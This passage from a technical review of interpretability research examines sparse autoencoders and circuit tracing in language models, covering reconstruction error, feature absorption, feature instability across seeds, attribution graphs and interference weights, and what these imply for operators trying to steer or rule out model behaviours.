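The 18.6% figure is much weaker evidence about what any method could achieve. It comes from one layer of one model, with about 60 active features, and at some other layers the nonlinear error fell a little as dictionaries grew. The floor also depends on requiring each activation to be a sum of a few fixed directions. A method without that requirement might have a lower floor or none.

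Gao and colleagues point out that perfect reconstruction is possible in principle but would be useless. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate entry for every activation and switch on only that entry each time. It would leave no variance unexplained (an FVU of zero), but we would learn nothing about how the model represents concepts. Reducing reconstruction error is therefore useful only if the features remain readable.

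Operators may still be able to steer what the SAE misses, despite the floor on its error. Much of this error is a linear function of the activation, so other linear methods, such as comparing labelled examples, might find the directions it lies along.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). He compared the effect with that of moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological because they did much more damage than their size seemed to warrant.

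A weakness of this comparison is that a completely random movement could be harmless for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and movement along the low-variation directions may have little effect on the model. A completely random movement is mostly along those directions.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that GPT-2's output barely changed when they rotated a real activation by up to about 40 degrees. Random activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones had no such stable range. GPT-2 was also more sensitive when an activation was moved towards another real activation than towards a random one. They took both results as signs that the model corrects small errors, as theories of superposition predict. A commenter replied that the results could follow without any superposition,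 as long as the model works properly and represents concepts as directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the comparison between directions. Moving 10% of the way from an activation x towards another activation y gives 0.9x + 0.1y, which adds a little of y but also shrinks everything in x by 10%. Much of the effect seems to come from this shrinking. When Lee and Heimersheim instead added a multiple of the difference between two unrelated activations to x, most of the extra sensitivity to real activations disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in that result.

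They then repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. SAE reconstructions still did far more damage than completely random movements of the same length, but about as much as movements along the new, more realistic directions. At layer 6 the last two did almost the same damage, but the match was less close at some other layers.

The errors therefore no longer look pathological, but this should not reassure an operator much. SAE errors are still roughly as harmful as other disturbances along directions in which real activations vary, and they do not fall mainly in directions that have little effect on GPT-2's output.

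Follow-up work also cast doubt on whether a list of active features fully describes an activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features. Simple mixtures did not behave like real activations, and mixtures that copied the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations came closer but still lacked the plateaus of real activations. The model may therefore depend on how features combine, which a list of active features leaves out.

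### What the errors contribute to a task

Average damage does not show whether the errors carry specific information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, examined a grammatical task in Gemma 2 2B. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should produce a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go" rather than "goes".

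The project team replaced each SAE error at the last token with its average over many prompts, in all but the last two layers. This removed any information the errors held about the particular sentence. The score dropped to 0.13, on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0. When the team then restored the original values of the 25 most important features around layers 18 and 19, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

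The team favours the explanation that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer could miss those steps and pick up only the result, in this case something like "the subject is plural". The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. A commenter suggested that the errors only keep the activation within its normal range. The team replied that inserting the errors from a different prompt pushed the model towards the other form of the verb, which is hard to explain if the errors carry no information about the sentence.

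This experiment supports the second premise of the ceiling claim, because the unread part of the activations was nearly indispensable to the task. But it also weakens the conclusion, because most of the errors' influence seems to have passed through about 25 features that SAEs had found. Someone who knew the right values for those features could therefore repair most of the damage without reading the errors. These results call for caution because the team studied one grammatical task and kept only 16,433 of 50,538 prompts, those on which the model was confident of the correct answer. The other parts of a model also often compensate when researchers disable one, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

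### SAEs for a single domain

Part of the error depends on the SAE's training text. If that text is a broad mixture, common patterns take up most of the available features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs even though its SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

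O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and they preserved more of the model's performance. Their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly, which suggests that they had learned many of the features that Gemma Scope lacked.

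The features were also more useful for medicine. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to hair cells in the ear, whereas the Gemma Scope features active on medical text included ones for the words "often" and "get". O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That seems too strong, because a nonlinear error remained and they had no independent list of the required features.

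Some of the improvement may also come from how uniform the data were, since they were mostly exam questions in a standard format. A medical SAE can't be assumed to do well on poetry or computer code, so an operator would need many SAEs to cover a general chatbot, and a method for choosing between them. Unusual inputs that belong to no domain would be the hardest to cover, and they matter most for anyone trying to rule a behaviour out.

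An SAE's training data can also determine whether it learns a safety-relevant feature at all. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. In that case, the operator could obtain the missing features by changing the training data, without a better method.

### Missed variance and missed behaviour

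An SAE with an FVU of 20% does not necessarily miss a fifth of what the model does. Recent results for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, show that the two measures can differ widely. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at almost every layer. The exception was the attention output at layer 2, where the larger dictionary did worse, possibly because of feature splitting (one feature dividing into several narrower ones).

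Behavioural coverage was less even. In the residual stream and the MLP outputs, it was high in the first two layers, fell markedly in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually recovered. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance coverage but generally improved the model's predictions. The additional features evidently captured something that affected the output but accounted for little of the variance.

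The two measures even ranked the SAEs for Qwen3-4B differently. He et al. found that SAEs explained much of the variance in attention outputs and notably less in the MLP outputs of the middle layers, yet the model performed better with reconstructed MLP outputs than with reconstructed attention outputs. They suggest that attention outputs carry relationships between tokens, which small errors may disrupt more easily.

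An SAE can also reconstruct activations badly while changing the model's predictions very little. End-to-end SAEs often do this because they are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in GPT-2 small along the error directions of such SAEs. The output changed little until an activation had moved about 50 units, and then it changed sharply. The average distance between two real activations at the layer they tested was 82 units, so a 50-unit error is very large by the standard of variance.

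Part of the mismatch arises because FVU weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, instead of how much the model uses it, and averages over many tokens. A few tokens can decide a behaviour. Averaging out the errors at a single token in each sentence was enough to ruin Gemma's choice of verb. An error may also have almost no effect on later layers below a certain size and a large effect above it, as the plateaus in GPT-2 illustrate.

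Even when researchers measure the effect on behaviour directly, how good a reconstruction looks depends on the scale. Using one SAE's reconstructions in GPT-4 was equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute, yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on the common scale, where deleting the activation scores 0% and leaving it intact scores 100%. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute because the common scale makes reconstructions look too good.

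Both figures measure how well the model predicts ordinary text when reconstructions replace the activations of one layer. Errors could add up if several layers were replaced at once. Neither figure measures how well the SAE preserves honesty, refusal or any other behaviour that an operator might want to control. Measuring that requires running the model with the reconstructions in place and testing the behaviour directly.

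## Whether the extracted features are the model's own units

An SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly and still use different units from the model. Suppose a model represents two properties along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have strength 2, so the activation is (2, 2). An SAE can rebuild this exactly from two features with those directions, or from a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 2.83. If the two properties usually occur together, the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. An operator who increased that feature's strength would change both properties without knowing it.

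Reconstruction error can't reveal this kind of mistake. Researchers have looked for it by changing the dictionary size, retraining the same SAE from a different starting point, and testing features on questions with known answers.

### One concept at three dictionary sizes

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature with an SAE of 1 million features, two with an SAE of 4 million, and eleven with an SAE of 34 million, each covering something more specific. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had described this feature splitting in a much smaller model. Larger SAEs also contain new concepts. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

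Splitting spreads one intended change over many features. To stop the model from discussing San Francisco, an operator with the largest dictionary might have to find and turn down all eleven features, and any they missed could keep part of the topic active. The narrower features help if the operator wants to adjust only one aspect of the city.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *A is for Absorption* that splitting need not be a serious problem, because the pieces are still easy to identify. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They looked for such splits by training a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and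 has a maximum of 1. Adding the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later feature added less than 0.01. An operator could use the same method to find the parts of a split concept if they can label examples of it.

### Features with hidden exceptions

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to track a concept but doesn't fire on certain cases, because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues discovered this with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word. The correct answer is always known, so they could check a feature on every token.

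For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries fitted to labelled examples. They compared it with the feature that pointed in the most similar direction in each of the Google Gemma Scope SAEs they tested. None of these SAEs matched the probes.

One SAE at layer 3 had a feature for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth the size of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply, but switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed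 the S component from its direction.

The training objective explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", at right angles to each other. The activation for "snake" contains s, and the activation for "short" is s + w. An SAE with one feature for s and one for w needs both of them on "short". If it replaces w with a combined feature s + w, it needs only that one, and the reconstruction is still exact. Chanin and colleagues prove that the average activity of the two features is

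activity = p_both × (2 − δ) + p_S

Here p_both is the share of tokens that contain both concepts, p_S is the share that start with S but are not "short", and δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If p_both is 1% and p_S is 4%, full absorption reduces the activity from 0.06 to 0.05. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases. In this proof, the combined direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the activity still falls, but only to about 0.054.

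The sparsity penalty therefore favors absorption whenever a specific concept always occurs with a more general one. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption occurs in them too, and it frees one of their k places for another feature. Absorption can also be partial, as in one artificial example where the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained for small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. They think their count is too low because it includes only cases where the main feature was completely off and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

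More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Its mean absorption was about 4% after 5 million tokens and 5% after 500 million. Roughly 1,300 of its features were active at once, far more than usual, so absorption is probably higher in sparser SAEs. Another approach, attempted in *Tree SAE* (2026), is to build the relation between general and specific features into the SAE.

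Absorption affects some ways of adjusting a feature more than others. On "short", the "starts with S" feature is already at 0, so clamping it to 0 changes nothing and the model still represents the letter. Clamping it to −1 removes s from "short" but overshoots on "snake", leaving −s. Switching off the "short" feature removes both the letter and the word. Turning a feature up should be affected least, because adding s to an activation works whether or not the feature was firing.

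Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the feature for the correct letter and setting the feature for another letter, chosen at random, to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, this changed the answer substantially on average, but completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Features from smaller dictionaries worked better than those from larger ones. If a feature for deception had similar exceptions, an operator who relied on it might miss the kinds of deception that had features of their own.

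### Concepts too rare for a feature

Some concepts have no feature of their own because they appear too rarely in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues studied this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a phrase naming each concept and took the five features most active on the phrase's last token. They then generated a written explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept.

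Chemical elements that appear often in the training data almost always had a feature, while those that appear rarely did not. In all four families, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features that ever fired. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues would expect an SAE to need about a billion such features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

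Claude could name dozens of streets in many of London's 32 boroughs, but the test found features in the largest SAE for only about 60% of them. The information about the others may still be present in combinations of broader features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An operator might be able to use such a combination, but adjusting either feature would also affect other places.

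The SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's own, so this study couldn't separate their effects. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on medical text and found features for specialised concepts, which suggests that the SAE's data matter. An important concept, such as an unusual method of sabotage, might hardly ever appear in ordinary text, so an operator who found no feature for it could not conclude that the model lacked the concept.

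### Training the same SAE again

If features were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should contain mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

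A larger experiment had less pessimistic results. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). By this measure, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and rules for matching features, so their figures don't contradict each other.

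The unstable features were also less important, and an operator would probably care more about the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each, taking four times as many unstable features because they fire rarely. Removing the unstable features barely reduced the variance explained and had only a modest effect on the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

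Longer training did not remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost none, but they explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features.

The amount of training data has a larger effect on which features an SAE finds than on how well it reconstructs activations. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same reference feature.

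| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, long before most features matched. The weaker matches could be misleading. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and computer code. The comparison varies the amount of training data, so it doesn't show how well two SAEs would agree if both were trained on 500 million tokens.

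Gerasimov and colleagues propose a partial explanation for unstable features. Several concepts may lie in the same plane, and a plane has no natural pair of axes. We can describe a position on a map equally well by its distances north and east of a point or by its distances northeast and northwest. SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different axes for the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but their features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region, even though the individual directions differed. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for stable features,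 so knowing the region narrows the search only a little. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

Retraining can also expose features that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some of the features scored well on automatic tests of their descriptions, but few were stable. Stability is therefore a useful check, but it can't prove that a feature is the model's own unit. Absorption follows from the training objective, so SAEs with different seeds could all make the same mistake.

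Dictionary size also raises doubt about whether there is one correct list of features. Leask and others (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued that SAE features are not canonical units, because they vary with the size of the dictionary and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. In a related experiment described by Chanin and colleagues, Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", which suggests that even a narrow feature with a clear label may be a compound.

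### Tests with known answers

With artificial data, researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one fired only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed part of the general feature into the specific one. An SAE can therefore find the true features, but whether it does depends on how they occur together.

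Whether an SAE finds the right features also depends on k, the number that may be active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment by Chen and others with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when k was 20, but only 23.4% when k was 50. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86% to 90%, but also increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. A setting that reduces reconstruction error can therefore make the features less trustworthy, and nobody knows the right value of k for a real language model.

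Board games are a compromise between artificial data and language. A model trained on lists of Othello moves is a real network, but researchers know the correct state of every square. Nanda showed that one such model represents the board along directions that researchers can read and edit, so they can check whether an SAE finds those directions. Karvonen and others have used chess and Othello positions to score SAEs. As Chanin and colleagues point out, that work did not test SAEs trained on language models, and few concepts in language have a known correct answer to check against, as the first letter of a word does.

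### Concepts that need more than one direction

Even a perfect list of single directions might not capture the model's own units, because some features may have more than one dimension. Engels's MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that the circles representing days of the week and months play a causal role in language models' computation. Engels argues that this refutes the idea that all features are one-dimensional.

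A circle of days can be written with two coordinates. If Monday is day 0, then day n lies at

(cos(360° × n/7), sin(360° × n/7))

Moving forward by two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Neither coordinate alone identifies the day. An SAE can still rebuild the seven points, for instance with one feature for each day, but none of those features corresponds to "two days later".

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, which can work badly when the model represents days of the week on a circle. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the line between them is only cos(77°), or 0.22, from the centre, while every actual day is at a distance of 1. An operator who stopped there would nearly erase the day instead of choosing one in between. They could avoid this by finding the plane of the circle and rotating the activation within it, which requires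 adjusting two coordinates together. Circles therefore make control through single features awkward, but control is still possible.

Concepts with several dimensions, such as days and months, may also contribute to the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and others (2026) that such a concept can have several equally valid sets of SAE features. Days and months are a very small part of what a language model represents, and it is unclear how many other concepts have several dimensions.

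### Recovery, meaning and usefulness

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that researchers often conflate: that a feature recovers a real structure, that its description makes correct predictions, that the model itself uses it, and that it is useful for a task.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can recover artificial features almost perfectly under favourable conditions, but they make errors when features form hierarchies or share planes, or when k is poorly chosen. Hierarchies and shared planes seem likely to be common in language.

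Descriptions do better, although the results from the random GPT-2 are a reason for caution. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested features for meaning without using any text. They calculated from a model's weights which ten tokens each feature promotes most, then checked whether those tokens were similar to one another and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, each of which was set so that half the features at a chosen layer would pass. A feature that fails may still be meaningful, since it might affect which earlier tokens the model attends to.

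The features that passed had the predicted effects. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng switched off features that had passed and compared each with a feature of similar strength that had failed. The passing feature had the larger effect on its main token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This is good evidence that many features influence the output as their labels would lead an operator to expect.

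Editing a feature can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and others, who constructed a direction from two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Editing the activation along this direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

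The route may not matter to an operator who only wants to change the answer, but SAE features still need to be compared with simpler methods. The survey reports a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. Directions computed from labelled examples scored 84.5 when researchers used the original activations and 42.3 when they used SAE features. The better setting for each method used a different layer, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Engels also got negative results when comparing probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe or a direct steering direction when the target is already known. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover concepts they hadn't thought of, or to use one set of features for many questions.

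Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, the share of the model's features that people have found has no fixed value, because San Francisco counts as one feature or eleven depending on the dictionary. Amodei's rough figures for that share therefore can't set a numerical ceiling on control.

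Features can give an operator real control even if they only approximate the model's own units. The operator has to test what adjusting each feature does, including on cases where the feature doesn't fire, because neither a clear label nor a low reconstruction error will reveal the exceptions. Absorbed cases, where a more specific feature fires instead, matter most to an operator who wants to rule a behaviour out.

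## How much computation has been traced through circuits and neurons

Even if every SAE feature matched one of the model's own units, a list of active features would only describe the model's state at one moment. Suppose an operator sees that a "basketball" feature is active after the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They still don't know which earlier features activated it, or whether the model could have reached the same answer without it. To find out, they would have to trace the steps of the computation, which researchers call a circuit.

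Circuits matter for control because ruling out a behaviour requires accounting for every route that leads to it. In 2025 Anthropic traced such routes through trained features. In 2026 several researchers argued that the routes could also be traced through the model's own neurons, and that the field had dismissed neurons too early.

### A replacement for the MLPs

SAE features are awkward units for a circuit. SAEs can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but the computation between them still runs through thousands of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features.

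In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the two steps are:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, a₃ holds the values of that layer's features, and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. The matrix D₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1 features write into layer 3's output. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

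A replacement model keeps the original model's attention but uses the transcoder in place of every MLP. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the set included only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Small errors are more likely to change the top token on such prompts, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

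The replacement model is still far from a faithful copy. Each layer works from the flawed output of earlier layers, so errors can build up. Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4 avoided this build-up because it replaced activations at only one layer.

### Error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues repair the replacement model. They run the original, record what the transcoder missed at each layer and token position, and add these errors back as fixed quantities. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws from earlier ones) and a rescaling step called normalisation at their values on that prompt. The repaired model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the repaired model to a Taylor approximation, which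 fits a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

Freezing those parts makes the input to each feature a plain sum, so researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens and the errors. The strength of an edge is the source's activation times the weight connecting it to the target.

Suppose a feature receives 3 from an earlier feature, 0.5 from a token and 1.5 from an error node, for a total of 5. Researchers can't trace the error node's 30% any further, because error nodes have no incoming edges. If every earlier feature also received 30% of its input from errors, researchers could follow 49% of the influence back two steps and 34% back three. A modest error at each step can therefore leave most of a long computation unexplained.

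The part that researchers can follow is still too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune this graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. People then group similar nodes by hand, because no automatic method the team tried covered every case. The diagrams in such papers therefore depend on both the pruning and the judgement of whoever grouped the nodes.

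### What the traces explain

Simple addition gives one of the clearest results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path works out that the last digit is 5, while others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph of the traced computation was right about the two kinds of path but not about every detail.

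It also contained a step that a list of active features would not have explained. Some features responded to pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. To see why the model needs these, consider a feature that fires when a weighted sum g of its inputs is above zero. For any such sum,

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. This means the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step, and the pair features provide the intermediate step.

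The model processes the Michael Jordan prompt along two parallel paths. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, and in the other, the name promotes basketball and works against football. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path. An operator could therefore change this answer by intervening on either path.

In these experiments the team usually set features to the negative of their original values instead of to zero. As in the flattery example, a negative value can offset influence that comes from outside the known features. The results are good evidence that the features in the graph can change the output, but weaker evidence that they account for most of what the model normally does.

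Ameisen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the method, which reveals less on many other prompts. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the project, reports that the method gives a satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. It adds that the graphs are hard to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. This gap matters for safety work, because researchers often want to know why a model refused or withheld something.

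### How attention patterns form

The largest omission in these graphs is attention. The attention patterns are frozen, so a graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after a prompt that already gave the "N". The graph showed how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to "DAG", but "National" appeared to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain. They also kept attention frozen when they tested the graphs, so those tests could not reveal the omission.

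Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes a query at the current token and a key at every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head brings from that key's token. Explaining where a head attends means finding which features in the queries and keys made them match.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces a drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy to specific features. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Harm features in the attention keys had combined with refusal features in the queries to draw attention away from the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

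A graph with frozen attention would not have explained that shift, but adjusting one dial reversed most of its effect. Operators can therefore sometimes control a mechanism that a tracing method leaves out, though the researchers had to study attention to find the right dial.

Such explanations may hold only for the prompts that produced them. A head that continued sequences in one dataset also copied, compared and formed acronyms on more general text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads across many kinds of text and concluded that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. ACC++, a method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), looks for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs no replacement model, but it too explains one prompt at a time.

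### Connections that mislead

To rule a behaviour out, an operator needs an account that holds for all prompts. The model's weights are the natural place to look because they are the same for every input. Researchers can calculate a virtual weight between any two features, which measures how strongly one would influence the other through the residual stream. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

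In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they think interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for explaining whole models. They trace it to superposition, in which features share a limited number of dimensions. The weights between those features then can't all be set independently, so some connections appear only as side effects of others. These interference weights either do nothing useful or make the model slightly worse. Attribution graphs, they say, were largely a way to avoid these weights, because a graph for one prompt includes only the features active on that prompt.

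For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has a virtual weight from each token to each possible next token, about 16.8 million in all. These weights all come from two matrices with a total of about 2.1 million numbers, so the weights can't all vary independently.

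Some of these connections are meaningless, even when the labels at both ends are clear. The strongest such connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E", other paths outweigh the connection to "utions". Anyone reading the weights alone would conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions". Similarly, a French feature's largest weights were to tokens in Arabic script.

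Turner and colleagues scored each weight on its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises without it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33 nats.

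Even after pruning, the one-layer model had too many connections to read. Writing out all the virtual weights had expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, and pruning left roughly 99 million. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units is the problem, and that the same model might look much sparser in other units.

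Whether an operator can ignore the interference depends on the goal. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that interference matters much less than real weights for alignment, though they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a connection that never matters on ordinary text could matter on a hostile prompt, and an operator who wants a guarantee could not ignore it.

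### The case for neurons

Circuit tracing with transcoders relies on a second network, which makes its own errors. Tracing through neurons avoids this problem because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. But researchers doubted whether the neurons had any interpretable meaning.

Two results from 2023 supported those doubts. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata cites both results and argues that better tools and newer models have overturned them.

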